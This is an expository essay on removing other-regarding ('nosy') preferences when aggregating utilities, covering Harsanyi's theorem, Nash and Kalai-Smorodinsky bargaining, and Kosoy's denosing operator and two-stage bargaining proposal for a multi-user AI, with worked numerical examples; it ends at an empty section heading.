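# Debiasing preferences in social choice: removing preferences about other people's lives, and deciding whose to discount

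## Utility functions, aggregation and preferences about other people's lives

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences, votes or judgments into one decision. An old difficulty is that people have preferences about other people's lives as well as their own. Someone may care about their own health and work, but also wish their neighbours well, resent their luck, or want them to give up a harmless habit. A procedure that combines everyone's preferences without adjusting them gives the preference about the neighbours' habit the same status as the preference about one's own health.

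Debiasing preferences here means correcting for this nosiness. A nosy person may be well informed and consistent, so "bias" doesn't mean an error of reasoning. Philosophers and economists have argued about such corrections for decades. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, recently proposed one for an AI that serves many users. Her "denosing operator" evaluates each person's utility as if everyone else lived the way that person would like best. To see what the operator changes, we need to know what a utility function is and how people have proposed to combine several of them.

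### Utility functions

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this with a person who likes bananas most, strawberries less and coconuts least. The banana is given utility 1 and the coconut 0. If the person finds a strawberry for sure exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, the strawberry has utility 0.7.

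The method works for anyone whose preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms. The person can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons are transitive. Mixing the same third gamble into two others, with the same probability, does not reverse their order. Finally, if one gamble is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some mixtures of the first and third are better than the second and some are worse.

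We could have chosen different endpoints. With bananas at 100 and coconuts at −20, the strawberry would come out at 64, and the new numbers would fit every choice the old ones did. In general, if $u$ represents someone's preferences, so does $au+b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, so the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Rescaling doesn't change which of two utility differences is larger. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the test for comparing differences. A person gains more in moving from A to A′ than from B to B′ exactly when that person prefers a coin toss between A′ and B to a coin toss between B′ and A.

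That test works within one person's preferences but not between two people. Hilary Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that each person's scale comes from that person's ranking alone, so nothing in the scales fixes how many of Ann's units equal one of Ben's. Without a common unit, "Ann gets 5 and Ben gets 3" has no comparative meaning.

Whether anyone can supply one is a long-running dispute. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes, held that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". Many modern economists agree with him; Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues against them. So does Harsanyi, who starts from a spare concert ticket. The owner asks which friend would enjoy the concert most, and may get the answer wrong, but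 a question that someone can get wrong is at least a meaningful one. (He admits that the comparisons become very hard in some cases, such as the pleasure other people claim to take in esoteric art.)

A planner can also impose a unit by convention, for example by rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. This lets the planner add utilities together, but it also decides how much each person counts. Someone who feels strongly about many other people's lives has less of the scale left for their own.

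### The Pareto principle and Harsanyi's theorem

The least controversial rule for combining preferences is the Pareto principle: if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. A stronger version adds that society should prefer an option that is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Neither version needs a common unit, because only the direction of each preference matters. But both settle few choices, because if just two members rank every pair of options in opposite orders, there is no pair on which the whole group agrees.

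The economist John Harsanyi got far more out of the principle by applying it to gambles. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supposed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences satisfy them as well, and that society respects unanimity about gambles. Society's utility for an outcome $x$ is then a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

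$$W(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x)$$

The strong version of the Pareto principle makes every weight positive. Harsanyi's original postulate covered only cases in which everyone is indifferent, and he noted that ruling out negative weights requires a further assumption.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use two people, here called Ann and Ben, and more fruit to show where the addition comes from. Both people like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is $a$, and Ben's for a strawberry is $s$. Society's utility is 0 when both have coconuts and 1 when both have bananas. It is $w$ when Ann has a banana and Ben a coconut, and $v$ when Ben has the banana and Ann the coconut. The unknown is $x$, society's utility when Ann has an apple and Ben a strawberry.

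We can compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Ben his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Ben a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben his strawberry. Each person has the same chance of getting each fruit in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. The first toss is worth $x/2$. In the second, the heads outcome differs from two coconuts only for Ann, so society values it on her scale, at $aw$. Likewise, the tails outcome differs only for Ben and is worth $sv$. Hence $x/2 = (aw+sv)/2$, and $x = aw + sv$.

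The fruit version assumes that Ann cares about her own fruit and not about Ben's. If she envied Ben, she would prefer the toss in which they do well or badly together. The theorem would still hold, because its general form uses utilities over complete outcomes, which include Ben's fruit. Society must rank two gambles equally if they give every person the same expected utility, so social utility can depend only on the individual utilities. Because society evaluates gambles by expected value, social utility must also be linear in those utilities. Harsanyi's sum therefore counts preferences that come from spite or envy just as it counts those that come from hunger. He was aware that people's lives affect each other's utility, since a note in his 1955 paper mentions that it depends on other people's incomes.

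The theorem leaves much open, including how to weight each person's utility. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism. One can always write the sum without weights, but only by building them into the choice of units. Philosophers have also challenged the premises, especially the Pareto principle for gambles and the mixing axiom applied to society.

The utilities in Harsanyi's sum may not measure well-being. The economist Amartya Sen regarded Harsanyi's results as "representation theorems" with little ethical import, since a scale built from gambles need not measure how well a life is going. In response, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start from an independently given utilitarian ranking of riskless options and prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank social states by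 a weighted variant of the utilitarian sum. Greaves thinks the dispute is largely about words, because "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. But with nosy preferences, the difference between utility and well-being is more than verbal, because Ann's utility can fall over something Ben does in private while her own life goes on exactly as before.

Harsanyi allowed a reader who distrusts people's actual preferences to replace them with the preferences those people would have if they had perfect information and reasoned carefully. The reader could also use the preferences people ought to have, but he wrote that this would "deprive the postulates of most of their individualistic meaning". Removing nosy preferences looks like a step towards this second substitution, though Harsanyi himself later argued for excluding antisocial preferences.

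### Two bargaining solutions

Bargaining theory avoids the common unit by measuring each party's gain from a fixed starting point. The disagreement point is the utility each party gets if bargaining fails; call it $d_A$ for Ann and $d_B$ for Ben. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed choosing the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the gains,

$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B).$$

Nash showed that maximizing the product of two parties' utility gains from agreement is the only bargaining rule that doesn't depend on the units of utility, never leaves both parties worse off than they could be, treats them alike when their positions are symmetrical, and gives the same answer when options they wouldn't have chosen are removed. The units don't matter because multiplying one party's utility by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same option still has the largest product.

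In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, which raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall from 60 to 56. Nash's solution maximizes the product, so Bill gives up the ball.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derive a different rule from a different set of axioms. It selects the best outcome at which both parties get the same fraction of their maximum gain, which is the most each could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point. Suppose Ann and Ben can share gains of up to 12 in total, but Ann can use at most 6. Nash's rule gives them 6 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives Ann 4 and Ben 8, which is two thirds of the maximum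 for each. This rule is attractive because better options for one party never reduce what that party receives. But many people will find the result here less fair than Nash's, since Ann gets less merely because Ben can use more.

Both rules depend heavily on the disagreement point. A party who can make the other miserable if talks fail bargains from a stronger position, and neither rule corrects for that.

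### Outcomes as lists

Nash's model also excludes nosy preferences by construction. Each joint outcome is a pair, with one entry for Bill and one for Jack, and each man's utility depends only on his own entry.

The pair is worth keeping even without that restriction. Write an outcome for $n$ people as

$$x = (x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n, r),$$

where $x_i$ is what happens in person $i$'s own life and $r$ is the remainder, everything that is part of nobody's experience, such as a forest that no one visits. A self-regarding preference of Ann's concerns only her own entry. An other-regarding preference shows up when her utility changes with Ben's entry while everything else stays fixed. Calling it a nosy preference adds only that it is a candidate for exclusion. Arrow drew a similar line between a person's "tastes", which concern their own consumption, and their "values", which also take in effects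 on others and ethical views.

Other-regarding preferences come in several kinds, and the list makes it easier to tell them apart:

- An *altruistic* Ann is better satisfied when Ben's life goes well for him.
- A *spiteful* Ann is better satisfied when it goes badly.
- An *envious* Ann minds the gap between them, so raising her own position would content her as much as lowering his.
- A *moralistic* Ann ranks the ways Ben might live by her own standard, whatever he thinks of them.

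Caring about what happens to Ben is also different from caring about whether Ben is satisfied. If Ann wants Ben in church every Sunday, she has a preference over his outcome, and it may be a kind one even though he hates going. If she instead wants Ben to have whatever he wants, her preference is over his satisfaction, and it takes in his preferences about other people's lives. For example, if Ben dislikes Carl and wants him to do badly, Ann now has a reason to want that too.

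Preferences over satisfaction can also run in a circle. Let Ann's utility be $v_A + c\,u_B$ and Ben's $v_B + k\,u_A$, where $v$ is the self-regarding part and $c$ and $k$ measure how much each cares about the other. (Both numbers already presuppose a common unit.) Substituting one equation into the other gives

$$u_A = \frac{v_A + c\,v_B}{1 - ck}.$$

If each cares half as much about the other as about themselves, Ann's utility is $\tfrac43 v_A + \tfrac23 v_B$. The formula is undefined when $ck = 1$. For example, two lovers who want only each other's satisfaction could both be at 0 or both be at 1,000, and their preferences don't determine which.

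Economists have mostly assumed away preferences about other people's lives. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, quotes Marc Fleurbaey's account of the standard practice, in which analysts ignore altruism and jealousy so that the allocation of resources does not depend on how much benevolence and malevolence the population contains. Manski also quotes Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who reviewed the experimental evidence that people have other-regarding preferences and who see little sense in computing optimal policy as if people cared only about their own consumption. Manski agrees with them and wants social welfare functions to reflect the preferences people actually have. He accepts that these include some people's preferences for more inequality or for discrimination against groups they dislike.

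### Ann, Ben and a private practice

In a simple example, Ben gains 4 from something he does in private, and Ann loses 6 from knowing that he does it. If a planner has settled on a common unit and equal weights, the sum is −2, so society bans the practice. Excluding Ann's disapproval raises the sum to +4, and society allows it.

The other tools do not resolve the conflict. The Pareto principle is idle, since Ann and Ben disagree. Halve Ann's weight and her loss counts 3, which turns the total positive, so the ban depended on the planner's choice of unit. If the two of them bargain with nothing else to trade, no change can benefit both, and whatever the disagreement point happens to be, ban or permission, stays in place. (The case also treats the whole 6 as a preference about Ben's life. If some of it were distress that Ann feels, that part would arguably belong to her own entry in the list.)

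Now suppose Ben is hungry and Ann cares about him. A meal is worth 4 to Ben. Cooking it reduces Ann's own comfort by 5, and his being fed is worth 6 to her.

| | Ben's own life | Ann's own life | Ann's preference about Ben | Full sum | Sum without that preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private practice | +4 | 0 | −6 | −2 | +4 |
| Meal for Ben | +4 | −5 | +6 | +5 | −1 |

The exclusion that protected Ben's privacy now leaves him hungry, even though both he and Ann want the meal. Ann gains 1 on her full preferences and Ben gains 4, but the corrected sum is lower with the meal than without it. Most people who would gladly discard Ann's disapproval would want to keep her kindness, but the two look the same in the list of outcomes, because in both cases Ann's utility depends on Ben's entry.

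Anyone who wants to correct for preferences about other people's lives has to decide how to do it. Removing them is easy if a table already lists them in a separate column, but much harder if one has only a utility function over whole outcomes. They also have to decide whom to correct, and whether to discount someone who wants to run other people's lives more heavily than someone who barely notices them. Finally, they have to say how much of people's care for one another is removed along with the spite, and whether any of it can be restored.

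## The denosing operator: maximising over other people's outcomes

Kosoy's operator evaluates Ann's utility as if everyone else lived the way she would like best. It works on a utility function over whole outcomes, so nobody has to separate her preferences about her own life from her preferences about other people's lives first.

### A bloc that wants to punish one person

Kosoy proposed the operator in a comment on Wei Dai's post *Morality is Scary*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong on 2 December 2021. Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI alignment, thought that most people get their morality from competing for status within their groups, and that an AI that gave them what they wanted might therefore produce a terrible future. In his view, only a small minority are unsure of their moral views and willing to correct them by reasoning, though many alignment researchers picture people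 in general this way.

Kosoy replied that a reasonable way of combining people's values should give each person at least a private utopia, as isolated from everyone else's as that person wants. Nobody could simulate an existing person without their consent. Dai asked why the combined values would include such a rule. If a large bloc of people wanted to simulate one person, X, to punish X, and only X and a few others objected, the rule could end up protecting everyone except X.

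For example, if 1,000 people each gain 0.01 from the punishment and X loses 5, the total is +5 and the punishment goes ahead. Kosoy's first idea was to have the users bargain instead, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. That guarantees X an outcome no worse than death, but she conceded that under Nash's rule a person whom millions want to hurt might not do much better than that. She proposed the denosing operator to improve on this.

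### The definition

Kosoy divides a complete outcome much as the list in the previous section did:

- $x_i$ is user $i$'s experience history, which is everything that user lives through. It comes from a set $X_i$ of histories the user could have.
- $x_{-i}$ stands for the histories of all the other users together.
- $y$ is everything else that the utility functions depend on, which nobody observes directly. It corresponds to the remainder $r$, such as the forest that no one visits.

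If $u$ is user $i$'s utility function, the corrected function is

$$(D_iu)(x_i,x_{-i},y)=\max_{x'}\,u(x_i,x',y),$$

where $x'$ ranges over every combination of histories the other users could have.

To compute Ann's corrected utility at an outcome, we hold her own history and $y$ fixed and take the maximum of her original utility over every life Ben could lead. Ben's actual life is still an argument of the corrected function, though it doesn't affect the value. We keep it so that the function is defined on complete outcomes and can be used wherever the original was. Ben's operator keeps his life fixed and varies Ann's.

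In the private-practice example, Ann's own life is the same whether or not Ben goes ahead, so her corrected utility is 0 in both cases, the utility she gets when he doesn't. Only Ben's gain is left, so society allows the practice.

If Ann cooks the meal, her corrected utility is −5 for the cooking plus 6 for Ben's being fed, or 1. If she doesn't cook, it is 6, because the formula includes the 6 for Ben's being fed even when nobody has fed him. Cooking therefore lowers her corrected utility by 5, and adding Ben's gain of 4 gives a total change of −1. Both results agree with the last column of the earlier table. To fill in that column, we had to know which part of Ann's utility was about Ben, but we can apply the operator knowing only her utility for each combination of her life and his.

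The operator has the same effect on the bloc. Each of the 1,000 members now has the extra 0.01 whether or not anyone punishes X. Only X's corrected utility still depends on what X goes through, so X's loss of 5 decides against punishment. This answer is incomplete if the members want to experience the punishment themselves, since the operator doesn't change preferences about one's own experience.

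It also matters who counts as a user. Kosoy restricts the term to people alive when the AI is launched. The maximum therefore doesn't range over the lives of people born later, and Ann's wishes for her great-grandchildren stay in her corrected utility, whether they are kind or cruel. So do her wishes about the forest. (Kosoy also suggests a stronger version, for outliers, that maximises over $y$ as well.)

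### Three utility functions

For the rest of this section, we represent each person's history by a single number between 0 and 1 and leave out $y$. Ann's number is $x_A$ and Ben's is $x_B$.

**Additive.** Suppose Ann's utility is $a(x_A)+b(x_B)$, with one part about her own life and another about Ben's. Changing Ben's life affects only the second part, so her corrected utility is

$$a(x_A)+\max b.$$

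The maximum of $b$ is a constant, and the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we are left with exactly Ann's preferences about her own life, including their relative strengths. The shape of $b$ doesn't matter. If Ann is kind and $b(x_B)=2x_B$, the constant is 2. If she is spiteful and $b(x_B)=-2x_B$, the constant is 0. These two versions of Ann have opposite wishes for Ben, but after correction they would make the same choices.

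**Envious.** Let Ann's utility be $x_A-x_B$. She does best when Ben has 0, so her corrected utility is $x_A$. This is another additive case. Now suppose Ben envies Ann equally, so his utility is $x_B-x_A$. Their original utilities add up to zero at every outcome, so a planner who adds them is indifferent between both flourishing and both being miserable. The corrected utilities add up to $x_A+x_B$, so the planner now wants both to flourish. I think this is about the most attractive result the operator gives.

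It also shows that corrected utilities don't measure how satisfied people are. When both have 1, the corrected total is 2, although each person's original utility is 0. Each person's corrected utility is calculated as if they still had 1 and the other had nothing, which can't be true for both at once.

In the **complementary** case, let $x_A$ be how close Ann feels to Ben, and $x_B$ how close he feels to her. Ann values the friendship only as far as it is mutual, so her utility is $\min(x_A,x_B)$. For any given $x_A$, her utility is highest when Ben feels at least as close to her as she does to him, so her corrected utility is $x_A$.

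Suppose Ann feels close to Ben at 0.9, but he is only being polite and feels 0.2. Her original utility is 0.2 and her corrected utility is 0.9. The formula evaluates her life as if Ben were a devoted companion, which he may never be. If Ben came to return her friendship fully, Ann's corrected utility wouldn't change, although this is what she wants. If she felt even closer to Ben and his feelings stayed the same, her corrected utility would rise while her original utility stayed at 0.2.

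The operator removes every dependence of one person's utility on another's experience, including Ann's wish for Ben to mean it, which few people would call nosy. Kosoy's full procedure returns to the original utilities in a second round of bargaining, where Ann and Ben may recover some of what the operator removed.

### Properties

After we take the maximum, the corrected utility no longer depends on other people's histories, so applying the operator again changes nothing and $D_iD_iu=D_iu$. For the same reason, the operator doesn't change the utility of a person who has only self-regarding preferences.

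The operator never lowers anyone's utility, because the maximum includes the lives other people actually lead. So $D_iu\geq u$ at every outcome, with equality when other people already lead the lives user $i$ would most prefer for them. Otherwise, the difference is what user $i$ would gain, on their own scale, if everyone else led those lives instead. $D_iu$ is the lowest function that never falls below $u$ and does not depend on other people's histories, since any such function must be at least as high as the maximum.

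The arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale cause no trouble. For any positive $a$ and any $b$,

$$D_i(au+b)=a\,D_iu+b,$$

because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change which arrangement of other people's lives comes out on top. Whichever scale we use for Ann, we get the same corrected preferences.

This doesn't supply a common unit, though. Suppose a planner has rescaled all utilities to run from 0 to 1, and Ann's is $0.1x_A+0.9(1-x_B)$, so most of her scale depends on Ben doing badly. Her corrected utility is $0.1x_A+0.9$, which runs only from 0.9 to 1. If the planner now adds utilities, Ann's life counts a tenth as much as the life of someone who cares only about themselves. It would count in full if the planner corrected before rescaling. The operator doesn't determine which order to use, and the choice greatly affects how nosy people fare. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky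 rule avoid the problem because their answers don't depend on the units.

The operator isn't additive, so we can't split a person's utility into parts, correct each part and add up the results. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ now be the share of the year that Ann and Ben spend in the city, with the rest spent in the country. Ann wants them to be in the same place, and her utility is

$$x_Ax_B+(1-x_A)(1-x_B).$$

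The first term is about being together in the city and the second about being together in the country. If we correct them separately, we get $x_A$ and $1-x_A$, which sum to 1, so Ann doesn't care where she lives. If we correct them together, we get whichever of $x_A$ and $1-x_A$ is larger, so she would rather stay in one place all year than divide her time. The results differ because correcting the terms separately assumes that Ben is always in the city for the first term and always in the country for the second.

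Something similar happens with gambles, such as a coin toss that decides whether Ann spends the whole year in the city or the whole year in the country. Her corrected utility is 1 in either case, so the gamble is worth 1. But no single life chosen for Ben before the toss would give her an expected utility above ½. The operator corrects each outcome before we average over the gamble, so Ben's imagined life can depend on how the coin lands.

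Finally, the maximum has to exist. Kosoy defines the operator for continuous utility functions and says that it relies on some assumptions about their domain. The maximum exists if each set of histories is compact, which for ranges of numbers means that the set is bounded and includes its endpoints. Suppose instead that Ann's utility is $x_A+x_B$ and Ben's wealth $x_B$ can be any positive number. Then there is no highest value for any $x_A$. The least upper bound is always infinite, so using it in place of the maximum would remove Ann's preferences about her own life along with her preferences about Ben's.

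### Arrangements that nobody could bring about

The operator maximises over every combination of other people's histories, even impossible ones. Suppose Ann and Ben have one loaf to share, so $x_A+x_B$ can't exceed 1, and Ann cares about his share as much as her own. Her utility is $x_A+x_B$, so she is equally happy with any division that uses the whole loaf. Her corrected utility is $x_A+1$, because the operator sets Ben's share to 1 however much she takes. She now appears to want the whole loaf for herself, although her score at $x_A=1$ would require two loaves.

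One could instead restrict the maximum to lives that Ben could lead given what Ann has taken, which in this example removes spite but keeps kindness. Ann's corrected utility would then be $x_A+(1-x_A)=1$ for every share, so she would still be willing to leave bread for Ben. A spiteful Ann with utility $x_A-x_B$ would still have corrected utility $x_A$, because Ben could always have nothing.

The version restricted to feasible outcomes has other problems. An outcome in which Ann eats half the loaf and the other half rots would still be perfect by her corrected utility, which is calculated as if Ben got the other half. Her corrected preferences would also change with the supply of bread, even if her original utility function stayed the same. And she would be just as willing to give up bread for Ben if he had to spend his share on a chapel he didn't want, provided that was her wish for him.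 Kosoy's definition avoids these problems by ignoring feasibility.

Another kind of impossibility arises when Ann's experience rules out some experiences for Ben. If she remembers an evening of talking with him, he can't have spent it alone on a mountain. The formula makes the substantial assumption that lives are separate enough for the two histories to vary independently.

### Fixing or averaging other people's lives instead

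Instead of maximising over other people's histories, we could remove them from a utility function by fixing them at some reference level $c$ and using $u(x_A,c)$. We could also average over them, which gives Ann's expected utility if Ben's history were drawn at random.

When Ann's utility is additive, every correction gives $a(x_A)$ plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice, so it doesn't matter which one we use. The corrections differ when the value of Ann's own life to her depends on Ben's. In the friendship example, a reference level of ½ gives $\min(x_A,\tfrac12)$, while averaging uniformly over $x_B$ from 0 to 1 gives $x_A-\tfrac12x_A^2$.

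| How close Ann feels | Denosing | Reference level ½ | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If Ann goes from 0.5 to 1, denosing counts the full gain of 0.5. Averaging counts a gain of about an eighth, because Ben would return feeling that strong in few of the possible cases, and the reference level counts no gain. If Ben really is at 0.5, the reference level gives the right answer and denosing overstates the gain.

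Denosing handles some forms of envy better than a fixed reference level or averaging does. Suppose Ann doesn't mind being ahead of Ben but minds being behind, so that her utility is $x_A$ minus the amount by which he exceeds her. Denosing corrects her utility to $x_A$, because in the arrangement she likes best, nobody is ahead of her. If Ben's outcome is instead fixed at a reference level of ½, each unit Ann gains below ½ counts twice, once for itself and once for narrowing the gap with Ben. Averaging also leaves some of her envy in place. An envious person would then have a stronger claim than a contented one with the same life, which is part of what the correction was meant to prevent.

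Fixing and averaging are both additive, and neither has the missing-maximum problem as long as the utilities are bounded. But someone has to choose the reference level for fixing or the probabilities for averaging. In the friendship example, a reference level of 0 would make Ann's utility 0 however she felt, so she would have no claim. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how we measure closeness. Denosing needs only Ann's utility function and the set of lives other people could lead, which is an advantage for an AI whose users would argue over any other input.

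The disadvantage is that everything depends on the most favourable arrangement, however unlikely it is. Let $p$ be how severely Ben is punished, from 0 to 1, and let Ann's utility be

$$(1-p)\,x_A+p.$$

Ann cares about her own life in the ordinary way when there is no punishment, but with the full punishment she is completely satisfied whatever her own life is like. Her corrected utility is therefore 1 at every $x_A$, so a planner who relied on it could give her any life and count no loss. A reference level of $p=0$ would have preserved her interest in her own life completely, and averaging would have preserved half. A parent who would accept any life so long as her child flourished has a utility function of the same form, so denosing leaves the parent with no claim either.

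## Bargaining twice: first on corrected utilities, then on the originals

In Kosoy's proposal, the AI first uses corrected utilities to work out an agreement. That agreement becomes the starting point for a second one, based on people's original utilities.

### The procedure

Nobody actually haggles. The AI knows everyone's utility function (a large assumption, since users may misreport theirs) and computes the outcome that a rule such as Nash's would select. It proceeds in three steps:

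1. It takes everyone's death as the disagreement point $d^0$ and applies the bargaining rule to the corrected utilities $D_1u_1,\dots,D_nu_n$. The result, $\mu_0$, may be a lottery over outcomes.
2. It evaluates $\mu_0$ by the original utilities, which gives each user the score $d^1_i=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[u_i]$.
3. It applies the rule again, this time to the original utilities with $d^1$ as the disagreement point. The AI carries out the result, $\mu_1$.

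Step 1 is stage one of the bargaining and step 3 is stage two. Stage two can't break down, because $\mu_0$ is always available and gives everyone their disagreement utility. Stage two settles the outcome permanently, although the users may agree to give people born later a say. If nine tenths of the users wanted this and the other tenth would accept it only if they kept their share of the power, Kosoy expects that tenth to keep its share forever. She accepts this in exchange for their consent.

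The meal from the first section shows why she wants both stages. Cooking lowers Ann's utility by 5, the meal raises Ben's by 4, and his being fed raises Ann's by 6. Suppose each of their lives is otherwise worth 20 more than death on the corrected scales. In stage one, the Nash product is 20 × 20 = 400 without the meal and 15 × 24 = 360 with it, so Ann doesn't cook. Stage two uses the original utilities, by which the meal benefits Ann by 1 and Ben by 4. Both prefer the meal to the first agreement, so Ann cooks after all.

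In the private-practice example, stage one lets Ben go ahead. Stage two counts Ann's disapproval again, so she would gain 6 if he were stopped and he would lose 4. Because permission is now the starting point, Ben doesn't have to offer Ann anything to go ahead. She can stop him only by giving him something worth at least 4 to him, at a loss to herself of less than 6.

Stage two can also remove things from both people's lives. Suppose Ann and Ben each have something in their own world that is worth 1 to its owner and −3 to the other person. In stage one they both keep these things, which leaves each of them with −2 on their original utilities. In stage two they both give them up, and each gains 2.

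### A private utopia as the lower bound

Kosoy wants the procedure to guarantee each user at least the private utopia she had described to Dai. Each utopia could contain any number of newly created people, and users who agreed on a common world could share one. She called this a lower bound that is easy to imagine, not necessarily the best outcome. She also suspects that most people care little about what happens far away. If so, separate worlds would already be close to what each person wants.

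Stage one favours such an arrangement because corrected utilities contain no preferences about other users' experiences. Users can then conflict only over resources and things that nobody observes. Kosoy claimed that the case for meeting the lower bound is much better here than when bargaining on the original utilities, but she didn't prove that the procedure meets it.

Before she thought of the operator, she had preferred the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to Nash's because of people whom millions want to hurt. Let $p$ be how severely the others punish X, from 0 to 1, so that X's gain over death is $1-p$. Each of a million other people gains 1 from their own life and a further $0.00001p$ from the punishment. Nash's rule maximises the product of everyone's gains,

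$$(1-p)(1+0.00001p)^{1{,}000{,}000},$$

which is highest at about $p=0.9$, so X keeps only a tenth of what life without punishment would be worth. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum gain. Even with no punishment, the million already have all but about one part in 100,000 of theirs, so X loses only about that much.

Kosoy acknowledged that enormous asymmetries in people's maximum payoffs might spoil this. For example, suppose nine people value resources in proportion to how much they get, and Ben needs only 1% of the total to be completely satisfied. Because the nine compete for the same resources, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives everyone, including Ben, only about 11.1% of their maximum. Nash's rule satisfies Ben completely, which lowers the others' shares only to 11.0%.

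The argument from hated people is weaker once stage one uses corrected utilities. The million no longer gain from the punishment, so even Nash's rule sets $p$ to 0. X then has their best available outcome and no reason to agree to anything worse in stage two. But a similar problem comes back when people want to punish someone who isn't a user.

### Splitting one unit

Suppose Ann and Ben divide one unit of resources, with shares $x_A$ and $x_B$. Ben cares only about his own share, and his utility is $u_B=\sqrt{x_B}$. If they fail to agree, both shares are zero, so the disagreement point is $(0,0)$. We use Nash's rule unless stated otherwise.

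First let Ann be spiteful, with utility

$$u_A=\sqrt{x_A}-\tfrac12\sqrt{x_B}.$$

Direct bargaining maximises $\left(\sqrt{x_A}-\tfrac12\sqrt{x_B}\right)\sqrt{x_B}$ and gives Ann about 72% of the resources. She gets more than half because she resents what Ben receives, so giving him more also reduces her gain. Denosing turns her utility into $\sqrt{x_A}$, so stage one is symmetrical and gives each half. In stage two, any change that benefits one makes the other worse off, so the split stays at 50%.

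Now let Ann be altruistic, with utility

$$u_A=\sqrt{x_A}+2\sqrt{x_B}.$$

If she could choose the split, she would keep 20% and give Ben 80%. Direct bargaining leaves her with about 5%. Her gain is already large because she benefits from Ben's share, and Nash's rule favours the person whose gain is proportionally smaller.

In the two-stage procedure, her corrected utility is $\sqrt{x_A}+2$. The constant 2 drops out as long as we also correct her utility at the disagreement point, so stage one again gives each of them half. Ann's original utility is then about 2.12 and Ben's is 0.71. Both of them prefer any split that leaves Ann between 2% and 50%, and stage two selects one of these by maximising

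$$\left(\sqrt{x_A}+2\sqrt{x_B}-2.12\right)\left(\sqrt{x_B}-0.71\right).$$

Ann ends up with about 14%.

| Ann's attitude to Ben | Ann's ideal share | Direct bargaining | After stage one | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | 100% | 72% | 50% | 50% |
| Altruistic | 20% | 5% | 50% | 14% |

Switching to the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining rule changes the shares only in the last entry, where the altruist now gets 11%.

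The procedure does what Kosoy wanted in both cases. Ann no longer gets a larger share by being spiteful. If she is altruistic, she gives away most of her half but keeps more than she would under direct bargaining. Ben also gains from her generosity, so the rule still lets him get somewhat more than she would ideally give.

Direct bargaining guarantees that nobody ends up with an outcome they consider worse than everyone's death. Stage one removes that guarantee. Suppose Ann is more spiteful and her utility is $\sqrt{x_A}-2\sqrt{x_B}$. Stage one still divides the unit equally, which gives her an original utility of about −0.71, compared with 0 for everyone's death. Stage two can't raise her utility without lowering Ben's, so she is left with the equal split. Direct bargaining would have given her about 95% of the unit. Many readers won't mind that someone this spiteful loses out, but Kosoy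 also wanted a solution that the vast majority of people would find much better than extinction. Whether the two-stage procedure provides one depends on how many people are like this version of Ann.

### Correcting the disagreement point too

The altruist got half in stage one because we also corrected her utility at the disagreement point. Kosoy's definition doesn't specify whether to do this. Kosoy calls $d^0$ "everyone dying" and uses it with the corrected utilities, but a person's original and corrected utilities for that outcome can differ.

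Altruistic Ann's original utility for everyone's death is 0. Her corrected utility is 2, because the operator imagines that Ben has the whole unit. If we leave the disagreement point at 0, she appears to gain at least 2 from any agreement, even one that gives her no resources. Stage one then maximises $(\sqrt{x_A}+2)\sqrt{x_B}$ and gives her 13% of the resources instead of 50%.

In this example, the mistake hardly affects the final result, since Ann gets 13% instead of the correct 14%. Stage two can't improve on 13% for both of them, because Ann wants more and Ben wants her to have less. But she reached that figure only because she wanted Ben to have most of the unit anyway.

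The result is much worse for someone whose wish never comes true. Suppose Ann doesn't care about Ben's share but wants him to go to church, which would raise her utility by 2 and lower his by 3. Her corrected utility is again $\sqrt{x_A}+2$, so with an uncorrected disagreement point she again gets 13% in stage one. In stage two she can't offer Ben enough to make him go, because even the whole unit is worth only 1 to him. She is left with 13% because the AI counted churchgoing that never happened as a benefit to her. If we correct the disagreement point as well, she keeps half.

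The repair is to set $d^0_i$ to $(D_iu_i)(\text{death})$ in stage one. The constants then cancel.

### Starting from death or from a random user's ideal

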